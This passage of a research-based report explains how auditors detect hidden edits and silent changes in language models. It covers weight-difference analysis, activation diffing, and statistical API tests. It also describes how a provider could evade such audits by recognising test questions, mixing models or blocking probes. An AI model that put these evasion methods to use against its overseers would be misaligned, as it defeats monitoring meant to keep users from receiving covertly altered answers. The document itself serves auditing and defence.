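Similar complaints about Claude Code appeared in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so the weights can't have been the cause.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results, which it considered acceptable. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. The tests had detected the change, but the company had misjudged how much a small average loss would matter to its customers.

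On 26 March, a change meant to save computation introduced a bug. The software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, it did so again at every later turn, so the model continued without a record of why it had taken its earlier steps. Users noticed that the model was forgetful and repeated itself. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for a long time, which diluted its overall effect and made it easy for tests to miss. Two unrelated internal experiments also hid it from engineers who tried to reproduce it.

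On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the text between the model's actions to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the later investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The release check had missed the problem because it did not include that evaluation, which already existed.

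The three changes affected different users at different times, so to outsiders they looked like one vague, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its employees' use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

### Companies as their own investigators

OpenAI's incident came from retraining GPT-4o, and Anthropic's came from faults in the software around its models, so none was a targeted edit to the weights. The incidents are evidence that a large developer's checks can pass while users get worse answers, but they don't show how often the same checks would miss a targeted edit.

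Each company also investigated itself. Outsiders can't see the request logs behind figures such as 0.8 or 16 percent, and they can't check whether a report omits other causes. The admissions are more credible the more they embarrass the companies that made them. Still, a company benefits from describing a fault as an accident that it has fixed, and only the company knows which incidents it chose not to report.

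The reports are also a biased sample, because every investigation began after people noticed a problem. Anthropic took about a month to find and begin fixing a routing error that affected nearly a third of Claude Code's users. A changed answer about one person's employer would affect far fewer people, and most of them would have no earlier answer to compare it with.

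## Experiments on detecting an edit from weights and activations

A user who asks where Watts Humphrey works can't tell from the answer whether it came from training or a later edit. Someone who can inspect the model's weights or its activations (the internal states that an input produces) has more evidence, and more still if they can compare the model with the original.

### Telling edited facts from unedited ones

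In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to detect whether a model's answer comes from an edit. They used two models, two datasets and four editing methods, and made 1,000 edits for each combination. The methods were ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, which uses a hyper-network to make many edits at once. They kept only edits that also worked on a rephrased prompt, and they tested the classifier on that prompt because an investigator wouldn't know the wording of the original edit.

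For each prompt, the classifier receives the last layer's internal state at the last token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. It combines many small decision trees and learned from only 126 facts, half of them edited. The table gives its F1 score in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged facts that were edited) and recall (the share of edited facts that were flagged). The same procedure scored 46 to 50, about the same as guessing, with data from the unedited models.

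| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |

Much of the classifier's success seems to come from the model's excess confidence in edited facts. ROME makes the model far more confident about edited facts than about others. MEND also raises the probabilities for unedited facts, and MALMEN raises probabilities only slightly, so their edits are harder to detect. With the probabilities alone, the classifier reached an F1 of at least 65 in every case. For MEND's CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, it scored 73.0 with the probabilities alone and 53.6 when it also had the internal states.

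The classifier worked about as well on instruction-tuned versions of GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. Changing the dataset as well had a larger effect. F1 was then 83 to 91 for ROME and 70 to 77 for MEMIT, but only 6.8 for MALMEN's CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, so the classifier missed more than nine in ten of those edits. The experiments did not test transfer to an unrelated model or to an unknown editing method.

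These scores also make the classifier look more useful than it would be when edits are rare, because about half of the test facts were edited. In the best case, ROME on GPT-J with zsRE, the published precision and recall imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.4 percent of the unedited facts. An auditor checking 10,000 facts, one of them edited, would get about 140 false alarms, or about 2,000 for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL with the same dataset. The auditor also has to supply the list of facts to check, so an edit to Humphrey's employer will go unnoticed if that fact is not on the list.

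### Why an edit leaves a trace in the weights

An auditor without a list of suspects can examine the weights themselves. ROME's update $\Delta$ is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row, so all its rows are multiples of the same vector. Singular value decomposition can bring out this regularity, because it splits any matrix into rank-one pieces:

$$\hat W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i z_i^\top$$

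The vectors $u_i$ and $z_i$ have length 1, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the size of the $i$-th piece, with the pieces ordered from largest to smallest. If the update is much larger than any piece of the original matrix, the first piece of the edited matrix is almost equal to the update.

Suppose that the original matrix has the value 2 in one direction and 1 in another, and that an edit adds 9 to the second:

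$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top piece now has the value 10, of which 9 comes from the edit and 1 from the original weights. Removing it undoes the edit but also deletes the original 1. If the edit had added only 0.5, the second value would be 1.5 and the top piece would still be the original 2, so removing the top piece would damage the model and leave the edit in place.

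### Reading and reversing an edit without the original

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to undo edits by removing the largest pieces of the edited matrix. They used ROME to make 310 single edits on each of four models. The table shows how often (in percent) the model's next token matched the original model's after the removal, and how often it still matched the edit.

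| Model | Original token, 1 piece removed | Original token, 15 pieces removed | Edited token, 15 pieces removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 93.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 78.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 62.6 | 24.5 |

GPT-2 XL had the highest rate, 94.5 percent, with 11 pieces removed. The models differ because the edit is more prominent in some than in others. The cosine similarity between ROME's update and the top piece reached 0.98 in GPT-2 XL but only 0.20 in Llama-3, where the edit was spread over several of the largest pieces.

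The rest of the next-token distribution also moved back towards the original. On the edited prompts, the mean KL divergence from the original model fell from 10.07 to 0.60 in Llama-3 and from 8.99 to 1.53 in Qwen. The old answers were evidently still stored in the smaller pieces, which agrees with MEMENTO, where old answers were recovered through the prompt alone.

Other editing methods leave fainter traces. The best result for single AlphaEdit edits on Llama-3 was 64 percent, which required removing 2,162 pieces from each edited matrix. The best results after 1,000 simultaneous MEMIT edits were 47 percent on Qwen and 67 percent on Mistral-7B. Youssef and colleagues chose how many pieces to remove by checking against the original answers, which an auditor without the original model could not do.

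EditScope is a tool for finding out what an edit inserted. It places the edited matrix in the model, feeds in five fixed, meaningless tokens, and trains the other weights of one layer until the model outputs the inserted answer. Training used 600 matrices, each with a different known edit. On new ROME edits, EditScope identified the inserted answer in 99.4 percent of cases for GPT-2 XL, 96.5 percent for Llama-3 and 91.2 percent for Qwen. On kinds of facts absent from its training, its accuracy was 87 to 99.7 percent across the four models.

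An answer such as "MIT" narrows the search but doesn't identify Humphrey. A separate classifier predicted which of 30 relations, such as a person's employer, had been edited. It was right 65 percent of the time for GPT-2 XL and 27 percent for Llama-3, compared with about 4 percent for guessing.

EditScope's accuracy also depends heavily on the editing method. It was above 99 percent for MEND and 66 percent for MEMIT on Mistral, but below 3 percent for AlphaEdit on both models tested. Youssef and colleagues attribute this failure to AlphaEdit's inserted answers being less dominant in the weights. EditScope doesn't need the original weights to read an edit, but it was trained on edits to the original model, so an auditor would need that model, or a close substitute, to make similar training examples.

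Another experiment tested whether a matrix showed signs of having been edited. It removed between 0 and 15 pieces of the matrix and counted how many different continuations the model gave to the same Wikipedia text. GPT-J gave 2.46 on average with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited weights, while Llama-3 gave 1.84 and 1.36. The smaller gap for Llama-3 leaves less room for a threshold that separates edited from unedited models.

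### Comparing the weights before and after

An auditor who has both versions can subtract one from the other, which removes everything that the edit left alone. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, showed that the remaining difference points to the edited subjects. MEMIT's formula for a batch of edits can be rewritten as

$$\Delta = R\,(I + K_1^\top C_0^{-1}K_1)^{-1}K_1^\top C_0^{-1}$$

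where the columns of $K_1$ are the edited keys, $R$ holds the required changes in value and $C_0$ protects old associations. Multiplying by $C_0$ cancels the last factor:

$$\Delta C_0 = R\,(I + K_1^\top C_0^{-1}K_1)^{-1}K_1^\top$$

Everything to the left of $K_1^\top$ only mixes its rows, so each row of $\Delta C_0$ is a combination of edited keys. The same step works for ROME. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and the edited key is $(1, 1)$, every row of the update is a multiple of $(0.25, 1)$. Multiplying by $C$ turns each row into a multiple of $(1, 1)$, the direction of the edited key.

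The rest is a search through candidate names. The rank of $\Delta$, the number of independent directions in it, normally equals the number of edits. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C_0$ gives perpendicular directions that span the edited keys, which form the columns of a matrix $V$. Sun and colleagues then put each candidate name into a generic sentence, run the original model to get its key $k$, and compute

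$$\rho(k) = \frac{\|V^\top k\|}{\|k\|}$$

The score is 1 if the key lies entirely within the space of edited keys and 0 if it is at right angles to that space. The score works without the wording of the edit because the key depends mostly on the subject's name.

Sun and colleagues also tried to identify the edited subjects by comparing the two versions' next-token distributions alone. The table shows the percentage of edited subjects that each approach found for batches of 100 CounterFact edits.

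| Model | MEMIT, from weights | MEMIT, from outputs | AlphaEdit, from weights | AlphaEdit, from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 95 | 88 | 96 | 86 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99 | 68 | 99 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94 | 59 | 95 | 51 |

This is direct evidence that examining a model's internals can find edits that comparing outputs misses. The gap was often much smaller with only 10 edits, because the changes in output were less likely to overlap. Having the original weights also helped greatly with AlphaEdit. EditScope recovered almost none of AlphaEdit's edits from the edited weights alone, but the difference between the original and edited weights identified nearly all the subjects.

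Knowing the subject, Sun and colleagues could look for the question that had been edited. They used entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, and ranked candidate questions by

$$\frac{H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}}{H_{\text{after}}}$$

An edit gives the model very high confidence in one answer, so the edited question tends to score high. For 100 MEMIT edits to Llama-3, the exact wording of the edited question ranked first in 51 percent of CounterFact cases and in the top 20 in 94 percent. On zsRE, the figures were 33 and 76 percent. Some failures occurred because the edit also affected other questions about the same subject. After an edit to where the band Anaal Nathrakh was created, the model's confidence also rose for where it "was developed" or "was formulated", and these questions ranked above the edited one.

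The method requires knowing which editing algorithm was used and having candidate lists that contain the right subjects and questions. It needs little data for $C_0$, since performance against MEMIT levelled off at about 100 text samples. The weight difference must also contain only edits, which is a harder requirement to meet in practice. If a developer also trains the model further, the weights change in many other directions, and the edit would probably be much harder to isolate.

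Sun and colleagues suggest that policymakers and model-hosting platforms consider making "edit auditability" a standard compliance requirement. Regulators or independent organisations could then verify that an update makes only the corrections its developer claims. But comparing a model before and after an edit can also expose private data. If a developer edits a model to remove Alice's phone number and publishes both versions, an attacker can use the difference between them to identify Alice, and may still be able to get her number from the older version.

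### Whether the location of a fact tells an auditor where to look

An auditor might hope to save effort by checking only the layers that store a given fact. ROME's developers chose which layer to edit with the help of causal tracing, the experiment that adds noise to a subject's name and then restores internal states. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work better where tracing finds the fact. They measured the strength of tracing at each layer as the fraction of the lost probability that returns:

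$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

For the Space Needle prompt, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring the states around one layer raised the noisy probability to 0.462, that layer would score 0.5.

One study applied causal tracing to 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each fact at several layers. Tracing often peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT make their edits, but edits in those layers still worked. At ROME's usual layer, tracing strength had a slight negative correlation with edit success (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8 percent.

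The contrast is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME averaged above 96 percent success at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and fine-tuning, and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Success varied much more in those tests, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. Causal tracing may correctly find where a fact normally passes through the model without showing where someone could have changed it.

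Wang and Veitch, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar result for a broader behaviour. Earlier work had selected 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B because their outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads made the model more truthful and worked far better than doing the same to random heads. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these stronger edits, changing 16 random heads often worked as well as changing the selected ones, and about as well as fine-tuning all the heads. Editing a single randomly chosen head was enough in 5 of 24 cases.

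The experiment covers one model and one behaviour, and truthfulness is less specific than a fact such as Humphrey's employer. It is still a clear counterexample to the idea that a successful edit reveals where a behaviour is stored. Both studies give auditors reason to compare every weight matrix with the original, since a change in an unexpected layer can be just as effective.

### Comparing activations on unrelated text

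The weight changes from fine-tuning may be too complicated to read directly. Model diffing, which studies how a model differs before and after fine-tuning, can compare activations instead. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of random text and averaged the difference in a middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens.

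They interpreted these average differences in two ways. One technique inserts the difference into a prompt and records which words the model then assigns high probability to. The other adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it generates text. For a model trained on documents with false advice about baking cakes, the first technique's likely words included "culinary". With the difference added, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced text about cakes. The random text had no connection to baking, so the fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations even on unrelated input.

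Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and the others had learned to give bad advice, to favour cats or to play a word-guessing game. An AI agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had been trained to do. With the activation results and five questions put to both the original and fine-tuned versions, it identified the general aim in 91 percent of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39 percent of cases, even with 50 questions. When a more specific description was required, the first agent succeeded in 30 percent of cases and the chat-only agent in 1 percent.

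The comparison does not require the model's immediate predecessor. For ten of the models with false facts, the agent did about as well when it compared them with an earlier version that had not yet been trained to chat, even though this version differed more from the narrowly fine-tuned models.

However, the traces come partly from the training data. Every document in the baking set is about the same subject, so the model can reduce its training error by leaning towards that subject all the time. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the traces substantially, and with equal amounts of both, the agents no longer reliably identified even the general aim. The mixing also weakened the false beliefs in one of three models, but much less in the other two. Broad fine-tuning for chat left little or no readable trace. A developer who mixes new facts with ordinary training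 data could therefore change a model without leaving the signal that this method detects.

A single ROME edit is even harder to detect. It barely affects inputs whose keys don't overlap with the edited key, so its average effect on random text should be close to zero. Minder and colleagues' models learned each set of false facts from 40,000 documents, so their results are weak evidence about whether an edit that changes one person's employer can be detected.

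### Larger models and unknown methods

Comparing the edited weights with the originals is most likely to work on a frontier model, because the algebra it relies on holds for matrices of any size. If a developer uses MEMIT on a much larger model, the difference in weights will still point to the edited keys. Reading an edit without the original weights is less certain to work, and was already harder in Llama-3 and Qwen than in GPT-2 XL, although these models differ in more than size.

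Most of the detection tests also assume a known editing method. Someone who wants to hide an edit can depart from the standard formulas, so finding no trace does not prove that the model is unedited.

Outsiders usually can't see a closed model's weights or activations. *Has this Fact been Edited?* suggests that they could in theory estimate the next-token probabilities by sampling many answers to the same prompt. That would be slow, because a token with a probability of 0.001 appears on average once in 1,000 samples, and the classifier uses the 1,000 highest probabilities for every fact it checks.

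## What an audit of a deployed model has to measure

In an audit, a model's developer or an outsider checks whether the model behaves as claimed. Once the model is in use, the auditor has to ask whether it has changed since an earlier examination and, if so, what changed and whether the change matters.

These questions can have very different answers for the same model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored commercial language models and found one that suddenly returned different tokens with the same probabilities as before. The likely cause was a superficial change to the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The change was measurable but may not have mattered to users. The Humphrey edit, by contrast, leaves almost every answer the same, but anyone who asks about his employer gets a different answer.

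### Four levels of access

How much an auditor can find out depends on access to the model.

| Access | Is it the same model? | What has changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Statistical tests against saved answers or a trusted copy can detect broad changes | Visible only on questions with a saved or trusted answer |
| Answers plus the earlier version | The same tests, with as many new samples as needed | Visible on any question the auditor thinks of asking |
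| Output probabilities | Tests can detect much smaller changes with far fewer requests | Shifts beneath the top answer also become visible |
| Both sets of weights | Comparing the files gives an exact answer for the files | Every altered matrix and, for known editing methods, often the edited subjects |

Whether a change matters depends on what people use the model for and how much a wrong answer would harm them, so none of these levels is enough to judge it by itself.

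Saved answers are a poor substitute for the earlier version because they cover only the questions someone thought to ask. If nobody saved an answer about Humphrey's employer and the developer has withdrawn the old model, an outsider can't find out how that model answered the question.

Companies differ in how much access they give to token probabilities. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the probabilities of up to 20 tokens, while Anthropic and Mistral returned none. Chauvin and colleagues later found that 23 percent of the model services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities on request.

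Even with full access to the weights, an auditor can't tell from two identical files whether the service runs either of them. In 2025, faults in the systems serving Claude also degraded its answers without changing the weights. Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can certify what they run, but these work only if the provider adopts them.

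### Testing whether the model is the same

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that needs only a model's answers, and applies it to APIs, the interfaces through which software sends requests to a model. The auditor asks the model to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia and collects an average of ten continuations per extract, each up to 50 tokens long. The auditor then collects the same number from a trusted copy of the model, such as one run from the weights Meta publishes for its Llama models.

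The test checks whether continuations from different sources resemble each other less than continuations from the same source do. For two continuations of the same prompt, let $k$ be the share of positions at which they have the same token. If $p$ and $p'$ come from the trusted copy and $q$ and $q'$ from the API, the test computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

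Suppose two continuations from the trusted copy agree at 12 percent of positions on average, as do two from the API, but a continuation from the trusted copy and one from the API agree at only 9 percent. Adding the two within-source rates and subtracting twice the cross-source rate gives 0.12 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.06. If both sources run the same model, the expected result is zero.

Gao and colleagues drew both samples from the trusted copy 1,000 times to see how far chance alone can move the result. An API fails if its result is larger than 95 percent of these, which limits false alarms to 5 percent. They tried the test on quantised models and on watermarked ones, whose word choices carry a hidden pattern that the provider can recognise. The median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4 percent. Power was much lower when the only change was to store the weights in 16 bits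 instead of 32.

They then tested 31 commercial services for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. A service passed if it matched the published weights in either full or 16-bit precision. Eleven failed, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A service can fail the test without giving worse answers. On programming problems, the size of the discrepancy accounted for only 39 percent of the variation in accuracy differences between services. In one comparison, two versions of a model had similar accuracy but a large discrepancy. Both solved fewer than a tenth of the problems, but one wrote incorrect programs and the other wrote nonsense.

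The test is less dependable when the change is small. Cai and colleagues tried to use it to distinguish models from their 8-bit versions and found that for smaller models its power stayed below 20 percent and was often close to the false alarm rate. They used the same number of Wikipedia prompts and the same continuation length as Gao and colleagues, so it is unclear why the results differ. Other methods based on models' answers did no better. Classifiers trained to tell original from quantised models by their text were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Models asked about their own size or precision answered correctly less than 5 percent of the time.

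Later tests are also statistical but compare other things. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the auditor also generates about 100 answers with a local copy of the model and checks where the API's answer ranks by its probability under that copy. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. The audit is harder for a provider to recognise because the auditor doesn't have to repeat prompts, but it requires the local copy. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to the tools an AI agent chooses, such as a search engine or a calculator. With enough samples, its version can detect any difference in how often the agent chooses each tool on the test prompts.

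### One token and its probability

Output probabilities allow a much cheaper test. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, because the result depends on which other requests the server processes at the same time and on the hardware. The test therefore averages the log-probability $a_i$ of each token over several requests and compares two periods:

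$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{before}} - \bar a_i^{\text{after}}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens that appeared. Chauvin and colleagues evaluated the test on 290 altered versions of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They made these versions by fine-tuning the models, deleting weights or adding noise. For the chance baseline, they compared each original with itself 1,000 times. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one. It also gives the annual cost of hourly testing at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

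| Test | Data from each version | AUROC | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 1 prompt, 10 runs | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on each question | 100 algebra questions, 10 runs each | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, 10 runs each | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability test did better than the algebra test, but their confidence intervals overlap, so its lead is uncertain. The two tests clearly differ in cost. The log-probability test could also detect a single step of fine-tuning.

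LoRA, a type of fine-tuning that makes low-rank changes to a few matrices, was hard to detect with all three tests. This may be because its changes were small, rather than because they were low-rank. One step of LoRA moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. ROME's changes are also low-rank, but a ROME edit can be much larger than a LoRA step.

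A single edit is more likely than ordinary fine-tuning to escape detection because the test prompts the model with "x", whose key probably overlaps very little with Humphrey's. This is a prediction, since the benchmark contains no edited models. If it is right, a test that detects one step of ordinary fine-tuning could miss an edit that completely changes which employer the model names for Humphrey. An auditor who knows about the edit can run the same test with prompts such as "Where does Watts Humphrey work?"

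### Comparing two versions item by item

To find out what has changed, an auditor can give the same questions to both versions, with repeated runs as in Cacioli's comparison.

The auditor should fix the questions and scoring rules before seeing the new version's answers, since otherwise they could easily pick the items that support a conclusion. Both versions must have the same settings, and alternating queries between them helps ensure that a temporary fault in the service affects both. The auditor asks each version every question about ten times, then asks the old version another ten times. Comparing the old version's two sets of answers shows how much answers differ by chance.

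Suppose that an auditor asks 200 questions and counts an item as changed when the number of right answers moves by at least four out of ten. These results are invented:

| Comparison | Better | Worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version with itself | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Old version with new version | 18 | 22 | 40 |

About 34 more items changed than chance would explain. If each of the 40 changed items moved by five answers out of ten, average accuracy fell by only 1 point, because 18 items improved and 22 got worse. A test of whether losses outnumber gains would show nothing unusual, since chance alone produces a split at least that uneven in about 64 percent of cases. The auditor therefore has to compare the number of changed items with the baseline expected by chance, as well as comparing gains with losses. Changes from one wrong answer to another need a separate count because they are neither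 gains nor losses.

The algebra test by Chauvin and colleagues is close to this design. It compares accuracy on each question before and after, and averages the absolute differences, so gains and losses can't cancel. Its AUROC of 0.878 supports the approach for broad changes, although Chauvin and colleagues used the test only to decide whether a model had changed, not to find the affected questions.

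For a declared edit, auditors should base their questions on the ways edits fail. The table gives one possible set of questions for the Humphrey edit.

| Group of questions | Example | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Declared change | Which institution employs Watts Humphrey? | The declared answer |
| Consequences | In which US state does he work? | The earlier version with the new fact in its prompt |
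| Changed context | The edited question after a text that mentions his old employer | The declared answer |
| Same subject | What university did he attend? | The earlier version |
| Neighbours | Where does Mike, his colleague, work? | The earlier version |
| Neighbours after a mention | The question about Mike after "Watts Humphrey works at MIT" | The earlier version with the same sentence in front |
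| General tasks | Mathematics, programming and other languages | The earlier version |

An audit has to give the earlier version of the model the same added sentence, because the CounterFact+ experiments showed that such a sentence can change an unedited model's answers. The model should also write full answers without being given the correct preceding tokens, since teacher forcing hides many failures.

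Reasonable guesses for Humphrey's neighbours are colleagues, people with similar names and other employees of the two institutions. An auditor with the old weights can do better by computing which names' keys overlap most with Humphrey's.

### Where to aim the questions

The earlier formula for missing a rare change, $(1-f)^n$, shows how much the choice of questions matters. Suppose that a change affects one request in 20,000. The chance that 2,000 random requests include at least one affected request is

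$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{2{,}000} \approx 0.095$$

so the auditor has a chance of about 10 percent of touching the change at all. Now suppose that the auditor writes 200 questions about the declared change and its neighbours, and that a fifth of such questions are affected. The chance of missing all of them is

$$0.8^{200} \approx 4 \times 10^{-20}$$

which is practically zero.

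Asking both versions 2,000 random questions once takes 4,000 answers, as does asking both 200 targeted questions ten times. But the random test's results would be much harder to interpret. In Cacioli's comparison of the Llama versions, about 5 percent of the items without a reliable change flipped between single runs. At that rate, the random test would flag about 100 unaffected questions and contain an average of only 0.1 affected questions. The targeted test would contain about 40 affected questions, and its repeated runs would help distinguish real changes from chance flips.

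The figure for the targeted test assumes that each question has an independent chance of being affected. If the 200 questions are ten questions, each in 20 slightly different wordings, and the change affects either all wordings of a question or none, the chance of missing it is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 percent. Poor targeting has a similar effect. If only one question in 100 is affected, a test of 200 independent questions misses the change 13 percent of the time. An auditor should therefore cover many different kinds of neighbour before adding more wordings of the same question.

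### Changes that nobody has declared

When the developer hasn't declared a change, the auditor has no list of neighbours to test. Chauvin and colleagues cite three such changes from 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

Cheap identity tests can at least flag that a model may have changed. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

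Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the test missed. The test raised an alarm only when the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so it would have missed small shifts. An alarm also doesn't show whether the provider changed the weights, the software or the hardware.

An auditor who has no hint of a rare change's subject needs to test a great many requests. If the change affects one request in 20,000, the same formula gives about 60,000 random requests for a 95 percent chance of including at least one that is affected. Running each request ten times on both versions of the model would produce about 1.2 million answers, and most of the flagged items would still be false alarms unless the threshold for flagging a change was very strict.

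The same effort would be better spent testing subjects where a wrong answer would do the most harm, or where someone has a motive to alter the answers, such as doses of common medicines, voting instructions and claims about the developer's competitors. The audit is then more likely to find wrong answers on those subjects, but it leaves the rest untested, including Humphrey's employer.

A provider that wants to hide a change can make the search harder still. Cai and colleagues describe how it could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the original model. It could also mix the two models, sending only a fraction $s$ of requests to the altered one, which reduces the expected MMD to $s^2$ times its full value. If a fifth of requests go to the altered model, only 4 percent of the discrepancy remains. Auditors can avoid recognition by writing new questions that look like ordinary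 requests, but the mixture still weakens the test. Providers can also restrict access. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token test there, though not on OpenAI's own API.

Of the four levels, only comparing both sets of weights lets the auditor detect a change without guessing which subject was edited. The comparison shows which matrices differ, but identifying the edited subject is harder, as the tracing experiments showed.

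### When an average is enough

All this effort is unnecessary for many uses. Suppose a company uses a model to sort customers' messages by department, and an employee needs a minute to redirect each misplaced message. The company cares how many messages are misplaced, not which ones. If an update misplaces 50 messages that the old version sorted correctly and corrects 50 others, the company is no worse off.

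A formula shows what this example depends on. Let $e_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $c_i$ be the cost of an error on that item. The average cost per answer is

$$\overline{c\,e} = \bar c\,\bar e + \mathrm{Cov}(c, e)$$

where $\bar e$ is the error rate and the covariance measures whether errors fall on the costly items. If every error costs the same, the covariance is zero and accuracy is all that the company needs to know. Accuracy is also sufficient if the costs differ but the update leaves the covariance as it was.

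Many flips also occur on questions the model was already unsure of. If a model answered a question correctly in five runs out of ten before the update, it was never a reliable source for that answer, and counting the flip as damage exaggerates the harm the update did.

An average detects a small decline on every question better than item-by-item comparison does. Suppose that the chance of a right answer falls from 80 to 79 percent on each of 10,000 questions, and that an auditor runs each question ten times on both versions of the model. The measured difference on a single question has a standard error of 18 points, far too large to detect a one-point decline, but the average difference has a standard error of 0.18 points, less than a fifth of the decline.

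Average accuracy is an inadequate measure of a model when some errors cost much more than others. Suppose that a wrong answer costs $1 on 990 of 1,000 requests and $1,000 on the other 10. The old version of the model makes 100 errors, all on $1 requests, for a total cost of $100. The new version makes only 95 errors, which raises accuracy from 90.0 to 90.5 percent, but three of them are on $1,000 requests, so the total cost rises to $3,092.

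It also fails when an error repeats. An uncertain model may give one customer a wrong answer and the next a right one, and anyone who asks twice may notice the contradiction. After an edit, the same false answer can come back every time, so asking again makes it look more reliable. Not all flips are due to uncertainty, since Cacioli and Xu and Wu found many that persisted over repeated runs.

People who work with a model every day also learn which of its answers they can trust. Gao and colleagues mention that an unstable service can make these users less productive. If an update makes the model better at law but worse at physics, a physicist may keep trusting answers that are no longer reliable. Separate averages for the subjects and groups that matter would reveal this with little extra work, but they would still miss a change to a single fact.

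### What the law asks for after a change

Three sets of rules show how regulators treat changes to a model. They differ in purpose, and most would not require close examination of a small edit.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The modifier then has to document only the changes and the new training data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

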